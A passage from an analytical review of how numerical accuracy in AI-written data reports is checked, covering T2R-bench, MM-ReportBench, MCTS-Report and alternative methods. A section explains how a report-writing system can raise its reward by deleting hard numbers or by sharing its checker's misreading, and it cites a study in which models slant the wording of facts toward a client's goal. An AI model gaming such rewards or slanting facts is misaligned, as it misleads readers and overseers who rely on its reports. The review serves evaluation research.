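One of the paper's comparisons is puzzling. To find out which part of the system helps most, Lin and colleagues removed the step that combines facts into conclusions and had GPT-5.5 string the calculated facts together. The average fell to 64.61, exactly the score of plain GPT-5.5. Taken at face value, this means the calculated facts brought no benefit until the system combined them, which would be odd because they should at least have made the numbers more accurate. Alternatively, one result may have been entered twice. The comparison reports only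 averages, so it doesn't show how NAC changed.

MM-ReportBench followed in November 2026, with 386 assignments on 185 tables and results for 20 models. Lin and Tang adapted NAC for it but published no separate score for numerical accuracy. They average numerical accuracy with coverage of key points and call the result grounded insight verification. DeepSeek-R1, which could run code to draw its charts, scored highest, at 59.4. Because this is an average, its numerical accuracy could be anywhere from 18.8 to 100.

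The coverage half is no substitute for a numerical check. It relies on BERTScore, which barely distinguishes a 2% rise from a 20% rise.

Numerical accuracy has even less influence on the benchmark's overall score. It makes up half of one of the four text dimensions, and the text as a whole counts for 60%:

$$0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.075$$

If two models were equal in everything else, one with every number right would score only 7.5 points higher than one with every number wrong. The overall scores (68.9 for DeepSeek-R1 and 66.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro) therefore provide very little information about numerical accuracy.

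The combined score also makes one of the paper's findings hard to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reports without charts, its grounded insight verification score fell from 57.3 to 49.1. Lin and Tang suggest that drawing charts may force a model to check its data. But the score would also fall if the reports without charts had equally accurate numbers but covered fewer key points.

A third paper from 2026, Lin, Zhang and colleagues' *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Table-to-Multimodal Report Generation*, uses a related check to guide a system while it writes. Teng Lin and Nan Tang co-wrote all three, so the papers show that the method is in use but don't independently confirm it.

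### Comparisons with human ratings

The main evidence for NAC's reliability is a human study in the T2R-bench paper. Zhang and colleagues selected 50 of the 910 assignments, covering all four table types, and six experts wrote reports for them. Six other people rated these reports and those of five models on the same three criteria as the automatic evaluation. The raters agreed closely with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

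The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.908 between the automatic scores and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The published comparison, however, consists of averages over all three criteria. The first two columns below come from it. The other two are the models' separate automatic scores from the main results:

| Reports by | Human rating, average of three criteria | Automatic score, average of three criteria | NAC alone | General quality alone |
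|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 96.52 | 89.32 | not published | not published |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.58 | 62.71 | 53.51 | 89.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.02 | 61.37 | 53.01 | 89.12 |
| GPT-4o | 62.56 | 59.29 | 49.35 | 88.72 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.06 | 59.59 | 47.82 | 88.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 55.09 | 50.50 | 42.25 | 78.07 |

NAC alone ranks the five models in the same order as the human raters, with a correlation of 0.96. General quality alone also gives that order, with a correlation of 0.93, which makes NAC's result less encouraging. The language model that judges general quality receives the assignment and the report but not the table, so it can't check numbers against the data. Better models tend to be better at everything, and with only five models, almost any sensible score will agree with the human average. Human ratings of numerical accuracy alone would be more informative. The six raters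 must have produced them, but the paper gives only the averages.

The figures in the comparison also have smaller problems. The models' automatic averages are identical to those for the full benchmark, although people rated reports for only 50 assignments. Two of these averages don't match the criterion scores. Qwen3-32B's three scores average 62.38, but the reported average is 61.37, and GPT-4o's average 59.99, but the reported average is 59.29. The six pairs of averages have a correlation of 0.99, so the reported 0.908 must come from other data, perhaps the individual reports.

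Reports by human experts averaged 89.32 on the automatic criteria and 96.52 with human raters, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that their criteria are stricter than people. For NAC, a stricter score could mean that the check finds errors that people miss, or that it wrongly rejects correct numbers. The experts' reports could have shown how often it rejects correct numbers. If careful experts got nearly all their numbers right and still had an NAC of 70, most of the rejections would be false alarms. But the average is compatible with any NAC from 68 to 100, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

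Lin and Tang ran a similar study for MM-ReportBench. Six business analysts rated 100 reports, and the overall correlation between their ratings and the automatic scores was again 0.908. The appendix lists correlations for seven of the eight dimensions, leaving out consistency between text and charts. Grounded insight verification has the highest correlation, 0.94, and the others range from 0.79 for the charts' appearance to 0.91 for the accuracy of their data.

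The 0.94 is the closest thing to a published validation of the numerical check, but it applies to the combined score for numbers and coverage. Coverage may account for much of the agreement, and there is no figure for the numerical part alone.

Even a high correlation would not prove that the scores are accurate, because a check that scored every report 20 points too low would still correlate perfectly with the true scores. In MM-ReportBench, the automatic scores were about 3.5 points lower than the human analysts' ratings. Lin and Tang attribute this to subtle numerical errors that the analysts probably overlooked. If they are right, the analysts' ratings are unreliable on numbers, and agreement with those ratings is weak evidence that the check works.

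### Answering models that are also in the ranking

The three models that answer the questions in T2R-bench are also among the 25 models it ranks. On NAC, Deepseek-Coder ranks fifth (50.96), Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct fifteenth (43.82), and CodeLlama-70B-Instruct twentieth (40.04). When one of these models generated the report being scored, its answer also counts as one of the three votes on whether the report's numbers are correct.

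Answering the verification questions could favour Deepseek-Coder when its own reports are scored. Suppose it mistakes a column of cumulative sales for monthly sales when it writes a report. If it makes the same mistake when it answers the verification question, its false number already has one vote and needs only one more. Models that don't answer the questions have no guaranteed vote, but some belong to the same family as a model that does. Of the 25 ranked models, 16 belong to the Qwen, DeepSeek or Llama families, including the three answering models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors than other models do.

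The results show no obvious sign of such an advantage. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct scored only 0.91 points more than the general Qwen2.5-32B, and Deepseek-Coder scored slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. The model writing the report also reads the table in its prompt, while the answering model writes code to query it, so a mistake in one role doesn't always recur in the other. Still, the four best models are within about two points of each other, so even a small bias could change their order. Rerunning the check on the same reports with answering models from other companies would show whether the order changes.

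### Testing the check with planted errors

A direct test would change some of the numbers in reports whose numbers are all known to be correct, then count how many of the changed numbers the check catches and how many of the unchanged ones it rejects. None of the NAC papers reports such a test, but researchers have tested other measures of factual accuracy in a similar way.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful model. The study used 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. For each answer, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase and four versions with increasingly many errors. In one example, the paraphrase correctly dates the adoption of the American Declaration of Independence to July 4, 1776. The first altered version changes the date to August 5, 1776, and the second changes it to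 August 5, 1781. The later versions keep the 1781 date and add further mistakes, including the claim that the colonies escaped Spanish rule instead of British.

They also checked the quality of the planted errors. For 20 of the questions, a human expert wrote another set of altered answers, and two evaluators compared the versions without knowing which came from the expert. The evaluators had no clear preference in about 83% of the comparisons with altered answers, and otherwise chose the machine's version somewhat more often. They rarely preferred opposite versions, but their detailed verdicts agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.11).

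The five versions of each answer have a known order, so a good measure should give each version a lower score than the one before. Gharsallah and colleagues tested nine set-ups. In six, a language model compared the whole answer with the reference and scored it. The other three split the answer into single claims and judged each separately. The best known of these three is the factual correctness score from RAGAS, a set of tools for evaluating AI answers. Kendall's tau measures only whether the scores put the versions in the right order. In the table, −1 is ideal because scores should fall as errors increase.

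| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judges the whole answer (six models) | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS, using GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| An open language model splits the answer and a small classifier judges the claims (two set-ups) | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

Judging claims one at a time worked better in the study than judging the whole text. This gives some indirect support to NAC, which also breaks a report into parts. But NAC's parts are clusters of sentences that can contain many numbers, and a language model gives each cluster a single score, so NAC partly resembles both approaches. The models in the study are also small or dated.

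Ranking reports in the right order is not enough to validate a numerical check, because a check that wrongly rejects a fifth of all correct numbers can still give worse reports lower scores. Gharsallah and colleagues did not test changes that leave the facts intact, and they name such tests as the next step.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) shows why a test needs unaltered material too. It audits language models that judge mathematical solutions, using some solutions with altered numbers and others left unchanged. The same model judged each solution three times. Under the strictest rule, which requires three approvals, R1-distill accepted only 36% of the unaltered solutions, mainly because 16.5% of its judgments ended without a verdict and the rule counts those as rejections. If the test had included only altered solutions, this judge's strictness would have looked like a strength.

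#### How such a test could work for NAC

The test could use the reports that human experts wrote for T2R-bench, after someone has compared every number with the tables. It would then take these steps:

1. Run the check on the correct reports. Every rejection is a false alarm.
2. Change one number in a copy of a report and run the check again. Repeat this with different numbers and different kinds of error.
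3. Record whether the check confirms, contradicts or fails to resolve each number, both the changed ones and the unchanged ones.
4. Compare the results for the unchanged numbers with those from the first run. If a neighbouring number passed before and fails now, the planted error has spread through the question.

The planted errors should resemble the mistakes that models make. In the sales report, the total of 2,190 could become 2,160 (faulty addition), 1,900 (the first-quarter total) or 21,900 (a misplaced decimal). Some copies should instead contain a wrong description, such as calling South the larger region, to measure how often an inherited error interferes with the check of a correct number. Others should contain harmless changes that the check should accept, such as "about 2,200" for 2,190.

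NAC scores whole clusters, so the test also needs a rule for turning a score between 0 and 1 into a verdict. The simplest solution is to check one number per question, as Lin and Tang do.

With the results, it would be possible to estimate how many numbers in a report are really correct. Let $f$ be the share of correct numbers that the check rejects, $m$ the share of wrong numbers that it confirms, and $a$ the true share of correct numbers, all among the claims it resolves. The score is then

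$$s = a(1-f) + (1-a)m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{s-m}{1-f-m}$$

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.58 on single tables. If the check wrongly rejects 5% of correct numbers and misses 5% of errors, about 77% of the model's numbers are actually correct. If it wrongly rejects 20% of correct numbers and still misses 5% of errors, about 93% are correct. The published studies don't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these two cases.

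The calculation assumes that $f$ and $m$ are the same for every model, which is unlikely. A calculated average is harder to check than a number copied from a table, so the test would have to measure the two kinds of number separately. It would also need many planted errors, because even if the check caught 80 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 71% to 87%.

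Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Gharsallah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which people wrote all the errors by hand, because errors produced by language models differed systematically from human ones. The errors that matter for NAC are those made by the models that write the reports. Lin and Tang read 200 such reports and found wrong numbers in 77. Marking each number in these reports as correct or wrong would provide a second test set with real errors.

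## Checks that skip the question and checks made during writing

Writing a question requires a model call and can introduce mistakes, so it is only worthwhile if it offers something that simpler checks lack. Four alternatives need no question. A program can search the source for the number, a model can judge the claim directly, a model can translate the claim straight into a query, or the writing model can attach a data record to each number before the reader sees it.

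### Searching the source for the number

Jia, Kamboj and colleagues (2026), in *Nomad*, describe a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. They score the numbers in these reports with fixed rules and no language model. The program treats each sentence, table row or list item as a unit. It extracts every number, converts forms such as 1.5M to 1500000, and looks for the same number in the cited sources, starting with those closest to the claim:

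| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same unit | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the unit has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the unit has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report, or in the log of Nomad's research | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, although the unit cites another one | 0.4 |
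| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, although the unit cites another one | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, because the cited sources could not be opened | 0.1 |
| Nowhere | 0 |

The report's numeric groundedness is the average over all numbers. If the sales report cites the table in every sentence, the program finds only the two copied numbers, so the score is 0.4. Correcting the two wrong figures to 5.56% and 2,190 would not change the score, because these values aren't in the table either. A model can therefore raise its score by including fewer calculated numbers.

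Jia and colleagues give half credit for a number that appeared in an earlier section, so that a report can repeat a figure without citing it again. But the rule also applies to invented numbers, which score 0 at first and 0.5 when a later section repeats them.

The search also ignores what a number refers to. In the paper's example, a report states that revenue grew 15%, while the cited source mentions 15% growth in users. To catch such cases, a language model compares each claim with its cited sources to produce a second score, called factuality. The two scores can rank systems differently. On reports about 50 research papers, Nomad scored 65.9 for numeric groundedness and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 64.7. For factuality, Nomad scored 45.5 and o3-deep-research scored 82.4. Factuality covers names, dates and events as well as quantities, so wrongly attributed numbers may explain only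 part of this gap.

Another result makes the groundedness scores hard to interpret. Across four tests, o3-deep-research scored between 64.7 and 78.0, yet the paper reports that only 22% to 33% of the model's numbers were grounded. An ungrounded number earns at most 0.1, so even with 33% grounded, the average over all numbers could not exceed 40 out of 100. Perhaps the scores are averages over reports, while the percentages are calculated from all numbers pooled across reports. In that case, a few reports with many ungrounded numbers would lower the percentages much more than the scores.

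Long, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *FinLFQA*, avoid the problem with calculated values by comparing numbers with an expert's answer instead of the source. Their benchmark asks questions about the financial reports of two companies, and the expert has already done the calculations. The program allows a difference of 1% and tries factors such as 100 and 1,000, so that 3 million matches 3,000 thousands, but this can let a misplaced decimal point pass. The method also needs a fixed question with a known answer, which a freely written report doesn't have.

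### Asking a model whether the source supports the claim

A language model can also read a claim together with the source data and give a verdict. A careful prompt lists everything that has to match. The prompt in *LOOMSUM* (2026), a paper on summarising documents that mix text and tables, requires the correct value, metric, entity, unit, direction and reporting period, and instructs the model to ignore how plausible the claim sounds. A good model given this prompt should reject the claim that North sold 950 units. A search for matching numbers accepts that claim because South sold 950.

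These judges can reject a claim just because a number is rounded. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) used two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3, to judge machine-written claims about tables. Llama often rejected any claim with a rounded number until the researchers changed the prompt. Most of the claims that Qwen3 rejected also differed from the data only by rounding. In the end, 16% of the claims were left unconfirmed by at least one model. A review of 100 claims suggested that the usual cause was how the data was given to the models.

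Judges also differ in strictness. *EJAI* (2026), a paper about an AI system for questions on data centres and environmental justice, compared two judges on 185 claims of all kinds. GPT-4o flagged 3.8% of the claims as unsupported and GPT-6-Astra flagged 13.5%, while 9.5% of the human labels were "unsupported". GPT-4o agreed with the human raters 90.0% of the time, slightly more than the raters agreed with each other (88.6%). However, a judge that approved every claim would have agreed with 90.5% of the human labels.

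Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested numbers separately. They planted errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI reviewers look for them. The numerical errors ranged from a changed second decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100. Each model received either a one-sentence prompt or detailed instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 also worked as an agent, in Claude Code, where it could run Python. The table gives the share of planted numerical errors that each set-up found, out of about 45 per field:

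| Model | Prompt | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 13.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 79.5% | 91.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Python | One sentence | 42.2% | 42.2% |
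| Claude Opus 4.7 with Python | Detailed | 91.1% | 86.7% |

With the detailed prompt, Python raised Claude's detection rate on the astrophysics papers by 12 points, which was statistically significant, but the gain on the machine learning papers was too small to be significant. With the one-sentence prompt, the agent wrote no code on the astrophysics papers and found fewer errors than the same model without tools. A check that relies on calculation should therefore require the model to run code, as T2R-bench does, instead of only allowing it. The study is indirect evidence for report checks, because its reviewers looked for contradictions within a paper and had no source table.

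High marks from a judge don't guarantee correct numbers either. In FinLFQA, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 13.6 points out of 15, although only 37.9% of the numbers in them matched a number in the expert's answer. Some of the unmatched numbers may be correct figures that the expert left out. On 50 answers, the judge's marks for numerical correctness correlated with those of human experts at 0.807, but the judge could see the expert's answer.

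A checker cannot directly read very large sources, such as the databases in *ClaimDB* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark in which the evidence for one claim averages about 110 million tokens.

Even on small tables, a verdict is hard to check without the calculation behind it. If a model rejects the claim that South grew 5%, a reader can't tell whether it calculated 5.56% or made a mistake that happened to lead to the right verdict.

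### Translating the claim straight into a query

A query does produce a value to compare. Rezgui, Saeed and Papotti (2021), in *Automatic Verification of Data Summaries*, took this route, as AggChecker had done before them, to check machine-written summaries of basketball games. One of their examples credits the player Bradley Beal with 18 points, five rebounds, seven assists and one steal. The checker handles such a sentence in four steps:

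1. A pattern search looks for words such as "points" or "assists" and takes the number beside each one, whether in digits or in words.
2. The team names in the summary's first sentence identify the tables for the game, and the player's name identifies the row.
3. Two small language models choose the column and the formula. The only formulas are looking up one value and comparing two values.
4. The program builds a query, runs it, and compares the result with the claimed value.

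The query for Beal's assists returns 4, so the claimed seven is wrong, while the points and rebounds pass. The query contains only the table, row and column, and the claimed value isn't used until the final comparison.

Rezgui and colleagues entered the checker in a 2021 competition for finding errors in such summaries. About a third of the claims it flagged were real errors (precision 0.329), and it found about a fifth of all errors (recall 0.205). They had expected low recall because the checker handles mainly numbers and the summaries also contain other errors, but it missed numerical claims too. It skipped all three claims in a sentence that refers to a player only as "he", because it found no name. It also couldn't add up a player's points over several games or interpret basketball terms such as "double-double".

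Some of its fixed rules are also fragile. When a sentence compares two teams, the checker assigns the first number to the first team. Given "The Nets lost to the Kings 107-99", it would assign the winning score of 107 to the Nets. In the sales report, it could check the 1,240 and the 0, but it has no formula for growth rates or totals.

Current language models can write queries with such formulas. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) uses several AI agents that find the relevant tables in unfamiliar databases, write SQL, and show the queries behind each verdict. On TabFact, a standard test of statements about tables, it judged 94.3% of the claims correctly, 5.6 points above the previous best. *Evergreen* (2026) checks summaries of large collections such as restaurant reviews. Its queries can call a language model to interpret the text in a row, and they stop once the evidence is sufficient.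 With a strong model, it reached an F1 of 0.94, and the time-saving measures cut its costs to about a third.

A model that translates a claim can also see the claimed value, which creates the same risk as in AggChecker.

### Attaching a record to each number before display

In 2025, Solatorio, a researcher at the World Bank, proposed Proof-Carrying Numbers, a protocol that checks numbers as a program displays the text. The data source supplies each value as a record with an identifier, the measure, the country or other entity, the date and the unit. The writing model must put each number it takes from a record inside a tag with that record's identifier. The display program then looks up the record and compares the values. It adds a visible mark to numbers that match, shows a warning for those that don't, and leaves untagged numbers unmarked. Only the display program can add these marks, so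 a model can't create one by writing "verified" or a tick in its text.

In a sample conversation, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412%, the model writes 5.69%, and the program displays a warning because this version of the check requires exact equality. A rule that allowed rounding to two decimals would have accepted the number. The model also describes the growth as "projected", a word that is not in the record, but the check doesn't examine such words.

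More seriously, this means a number can be checked against the wrong record. Suppose a model writes that North sold 950 units and tags the number with the record for South's second quarter. The number matches the record, so the false sentence gets a mark. A reader can display the record's details and see that it belongs to South, but few readers will do this for every number.

Calculated values have no record of their own. In the sales report, the 1,240 and the 0 would be marked, but the correct 24% would look as uncertain as the false 5% and 2,160. Solatorio suggests extending the protocol to ratios and totals by calculating them from several records. The protocol also depends on the model to add the tags. Solatorio mentions that models did so fairly reliably in early experiments, but gives no figures. A forgotten tag does limited harm because it leaves a correct number unmarked and never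 marks a wrong one.

### Rewarding drafts for confirmed numbers

A check can also guide a system while it writes. MCTS-Report, which Lin and colleagues presented in August 2026, uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The search tries many sequences of steps, such as planning the chapters, drawing a chart and writing a paragraph, and returns most often to the sequences that have led to good results. In each of ten rounds, the system selects a partial report, adds a step, quickly completes a draft and scores it. The score then counts towards every step that led to the draft.

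To choose a step, the system first tries any that it has not yet used at that point. After that, it takes the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q}{N} + 1.414\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{total}}}{N}}$$

where $Q$ is the sum of the rewards from drafts that used the step, $N$ is how often the system has tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is how often it has visited the partial report. The first term favours steps with a high average reward, and the second favours those it has rarely tried.

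The reward has four parts, each worth up to 1, for numerical accuracy, structure, charts and novelty. To score numerical accuracy, the system extracts all numerical claims from the draft, writes an SQL query for each, and runs it on the source tables. The score is the share of claims that match the query results to within 1%.

MCTS-Report, using DeepSeek-R1 as its language model, scored 73.1 for numerical accuracy, compared with 59.4 for DeepSeek-R1 alone and 91.2 for human experts. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward and let the search choose at random, the average over all criteria fell by 10.6 points, with numerical accuracy affected most. This experiment removed all four parts of the reward together, so it doesn't show how much the SQL check contributed.

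They also read 200 sampled reports by hand and put numerical hallucination at 24.6%, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-R1 alone, the best baseline. These may not be shares of reports, because 24.6% of 200 is not a whole number. The figures come from a chart of error types and could be shares of all errors. If so, the percentage could fall simply because other errors became more common.

The baseline figures are also in doubt because they may come from a different benchmark, MM-ReportBench. Lin and Tang also reported 38.5% for their sample of 200 reports there. The numerical scores of DeepSeek-R1 (59.4) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (57.3) are identical to their MM-ReportBench scores for numbers and key points combined. If the baselines do come from that benchmark, the reported gains compare results from two different tests.

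#### When the writer also writes the queries

MCTS-Report uses one language model for everything, including writing the report and the queries that check it, so a wrong draft can get a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose the model writes queries that treat a column of cumulative sales as monthly sales. One draft makes ten correct claims, three of them about monthly sales. The queries contradict those three, so the draft gets a reward of 0.7. Another draft misreads the column in the same way. Three of its ten claims are wrong, but the queries confirm all ten, so it gets a reward of 1. The search then favours the steps that produced the second draft.

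A system can also earn a higher reward by leaving out difficult numbers. If the SQL check makes no mistakes, it confirms three of the five claims in the sales report, for a reward of 0.6. If the system deletes both growth rates and the total, only the two copied numbers remain and the reward rises to 1. This removes the correct 24% along with the two errors. The novelty part of the reward partly discourages such deletions, because it favours findings that go beyond simple totals and comparisons.

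For both reasons, the reward can't also be used to evaluate the finished report. The search selects drafts that score well, and some score well only because the check made a mistake. Comparing more drafts gives it more chances to select one of these. Lin and colleagues therefore use GPT-4o, which has no part in the reward, to score the finished report.

Keeping the two apart is right, but GPT-4o is a weak choice for the numerical part. The tables in the benchmark average 420,000 cells, far more than GPT-4o can read at once, and a verdict reached without a calculation is least reliable for totals and averages. GPT-4o also writes the reports in one tested version of MCTS-Report. A stronger test would use models from other companies to write the questions and calculate the answers, and have a person check a sample of the results.

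Nomad uses separate models to propose and verify each finding. OpenAI's o3 explores the sources and proposes a finding. The verifier, Llama 3.3 70B, receives only the finding, without its citations or the reasoning behind it. It splits the finding into single claims, searches the sources again, and judges each claim true or false. Then o3 revises the finding until it scores high enough or the system stops. Jia and colleagues did not test Nomad without the verifier, so how much it helps is unknown. The verifier also runs before the system writes the full report, so it does not check any numbers that the report adds later.

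A model's feedback on its own answers seems to help little. In FinLFQA, models ran the code behind their answers, criticised the answers, and revised them. GPT-4o's judge score fell from 13.7 to 13.5, and its F1 for matching the expert's numbers fell from 39.4 to 38.9. A small Llama model improved with feedback from a much larger one, and another with feedback from a model of the same size trained on financial data. These models are older, and stronger ones may correct themselves better.

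### What the question adds

The table compares the methods on the sales report, with the claim that North sold 950 units added. It assumes that no model makes a mistake. A direct judge would then get every claim right, so the table leaves it out:

| Claim | Correct? | Number search | Attached record | Direct query | Questions, as in T2R-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North sold 1,240 units | yes | found | marked | confirmed | confirmed |
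| North grew 24% | yes | not found | unmarked | confirmed | confirmed |
| South grew 5% | no | not found | unmarked | contradicted | contradicted |
| South had 0 returns | yes | found | marked | confirmed | unresolved |
| The regions sold 2,160 units | no | not found | unmarked | contradicted | contradicted |
| North sold 950 units | no | found | marked, if tagged with South's record | contradicted | contradicted |

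A direct query does at least as well as a question on all six claims. The one difference, the unresolved zero, comes from T2R-bench's voting rule, not its questions. Any reason to prefer questions must therefore come from other advantages.

One advantage of questions is that people can read them. Anyone who knows the sales table can see that "How many units did North sell?" doesn't specify which quarter, whereas the SQL queries that Thucy displays are useful mainly to people who know SQL. Writing a question also makes the model replace a word such as "he" with a name, since the model that answers the question won't see the rest of the report.

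A question also has the advantage of not depending on a particular tool. One model can answer it in Python, another in SQL, and a person with a spreadsheet. These three answers are less likely to share a programming error, although they can still share a misreading of the question.

A question can also hide the claimed value from the model that calculates the answer. This is a strong argument against having a model translate the full claim, but a program could provide the same protection by blanking out the number first.

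The main argument against questions is that each one can lose or distort information. A model that translates a claim directly receives the sentence and the column headings together. In T2R-bench, no model receives both, so any detail left out of the question is lost.

Writing a question adds only one model call for each sentence cluster. T2R-bench makes six calls: one to write the question, three to answer it, one to vote and one to compare. The direct route would take five if three models translated the claim and the voting and comparison stayed the same. A single direct query needs only one call, but it has no vote to catch its mistakes.

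It is still unclear whether using questions makes the check more accurate. The 2018 comparison in the AggChecker study is too old to settle this, and the NAC papers don't repeat the comparison. A fair test would give the same three models the same claims twice, once as questions and once as sentences with the number blanked out, and count the errors in each set of answers.

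## What a matching number does not establish

A report can mislead its readers even if every number in it matches the source data. For example, it can give a false reason for a correct figure or leave out the figure that matters most.

In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) had language models write single sentences about Wikipedia tables and asked annotators to mark the errors. Annotators were to label a claim incorrect if it contradicted the table, not checkable if the table lacked the information to check it, and misleading if it gave a false impression in context. The instructions include a medal table for the 2024 Olympics and a claim that China won the most gold medals in Paris and came first overall. All three labels fit parts of this claim. "First overall" is incorrect because the table ranks China second. "The most" is misleading because China and the United States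 both won 40 gold medals. "In Paris" is not checkable because the table doesn't mention the city.

In 3,000 sentences from four open models, the annotators marked 795 incorrect passages, 234 misleading ones and 195 that were not checkable. About 35% of these errors therefore did not plainly contradict the table. The share is approximate because the annotators sometimes used "incorrect" and "misleading" interchangeably. It may also differ in long reports, which have more room for explanations and advice than a single sentence.

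### Claims without numbers

A digit search misses numbers written as words, and it also misses the many claims that contain no number. A report on the sales table could state that sales rose in both regions (a trend), that North is the larger region (a ranking), that North grew faster because it hired more staff (a cause), or that the company should move staff from South to North (a recommendation). The Numerical Accuracy Criterion skips all four. The table confirms the first two, but it contains nothing about staff, so it can't confirm the cause or support the recommendation that depends on it. If the report states the cause in a sentence with a number, such as "North hired more staff and therefore sold 24% more", the check confirms only the 24%.

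The warehouse report that Zhang and colleagues print concludes that one employee, Li Kaihua, is more efficient than another, Wang Jing, and on that basis recommends special training for Wang Jing. But the table records no working times. The report assumes that every delivery took equally long, so its "efficiency" only reflects the size of the deliveries. It also describes the incoming quantity as slightly higher than the outgoing one, but the table gives 469 pieces in and 279 out, a difference of 68%. Correcting the report's faulty totals would not remove any of these claims.

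Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, offer a check that also covers sentences without numbers. Their method, QASemConsistency, splits a sentence into the single relations between an action and its participants, time, place or cause. It writes each relation as a short question with its answer. For the sentence "North outsold South because it hired more staff", the result would look roughly like this:

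| Question | Answer in the report | Does the sales table support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who outsold someone? | North | yes |
| Whom did someone outsell? | South | yes |
| Why did someone outsell someone? | because it hired more staff | no |
| Who hired someone? | North | no |
| Whom did someone hire? | more staff | no |

A person or a language model judges whether the source supports each question-answer pair, so no model has to answer the questions. The score is the share of supported pairs, here 40%. Words such as "someone" replace most of the sentence's other details in each question, so the question inherits fewer errors. In one of the paper's examples, a summary states that a man died of measles, although the source article leaves the cause of death open. An older method uses the question "Who died of measles?", so the correct detail "a man" fails along with the unsupported cause. QASemConsistency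 uses "Who died?" as a separate question, so only the cause fails.

Three people judged each of 3,098 such pairs. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 for news summaries, 0.79 for biographies and 0.67 for answers from AI search engines. Earlier annotators who marked individual wrong words in the same collection of news summaries reached only 0.35. When people compared 37 pairs of summaries for accuracy, their verdicts correlated at 0.73 with the difference in QASemConsistency scores and at 0.20 with the difference in scores from the older question method. The older method did slightly better on 16 pairs of biographies, but that sample was too small to show which method is better.

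These correlations use human judgments of the pairs. When GPT-4o judged the pairs instead, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported pairs) was 75.7% to 82.4%, and the correlation for summaries fell to 0.54. The question form seems to improve accuracy. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, was 3.3 to 6.3 points more accurate on the pairs than on the same content rewritten as statements, although an even smaller model did the rewriting and may have introduced mistakes.

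Cattan and colleagues tested the method on texts, not tables. To confirm from a table that North outsold South, a model has to compare two cells, and on a large table it would need code. The method doesn't separate adjectives from their nouns, so "South's loyal customers bought 950 units" produces a question whose answer is "South's loyal customers", and the unsupported "loyal" makes an otherwise correct pair incorrect. It also misses causes that a text only implies. A reader of "North hired more staff. Its sales rose 24%" will probably connect the two sentences, but the method checks them separately.

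### True numbers that mislead

"All of the company's returns in the second quarter came from North" is true, because North had 12 returns and South had none. A reader might conclude that North has a quality problem, yet customers returned fewer than 1% of its 1,240 units. Word choice can also affect what a reader concludes. A numerical check treats "South managed just 950 units" and "South climbed to 950 units" alike because they contain the same number.

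*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) measures how far a client's interests change the way language models present fixed facts. It uses 160 fictional scenarios about decisions such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. Every model wrote one neutral summary and one for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The 12 model set-ups rarely left out more facts in the second summary, but they tended to put favourable facts earlier and describe the facts more favourably. In one example, a maximum of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900".

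A language model scored the wording of each mention of a fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral, and −1 if it worked against the goal. GPT-5.4's average score rose by 0.20 when it had a goal, equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable. The largest increase was 0.30, for DeepSeek v4 with reasoning on. Most of the facts contained no numbers, so the study doesn't show how strongly models slant numerical claims.

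*Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which comes closer to data reports, examined 480 model responses about statistical results. The prompts ranged from neutral to explicitly asking the model to discredit or support a finding. The tone changed in far more cases than the factual claims did. Critical prompts produced defensive, heavily hedged wording regardless of the data. However, neither the tone nor the factual claims changed much when the data contained a confounder, a third factor that explains an apparent effect.

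People can mislead with correct numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong*, classified the faults in 700 published claims and charts under six headings: data, analysis, visual design, text, reasoning and interpretation. They note that tools such as AggChecker mainly test individual claims or query results. Such checks miss faults such as cherry-picked figures and unjustified conclusions about causes. The collection can't show how common each fault is, because the researchers deliberately chose sources likely to contain problems.

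### The right calculation of the wrong quantity

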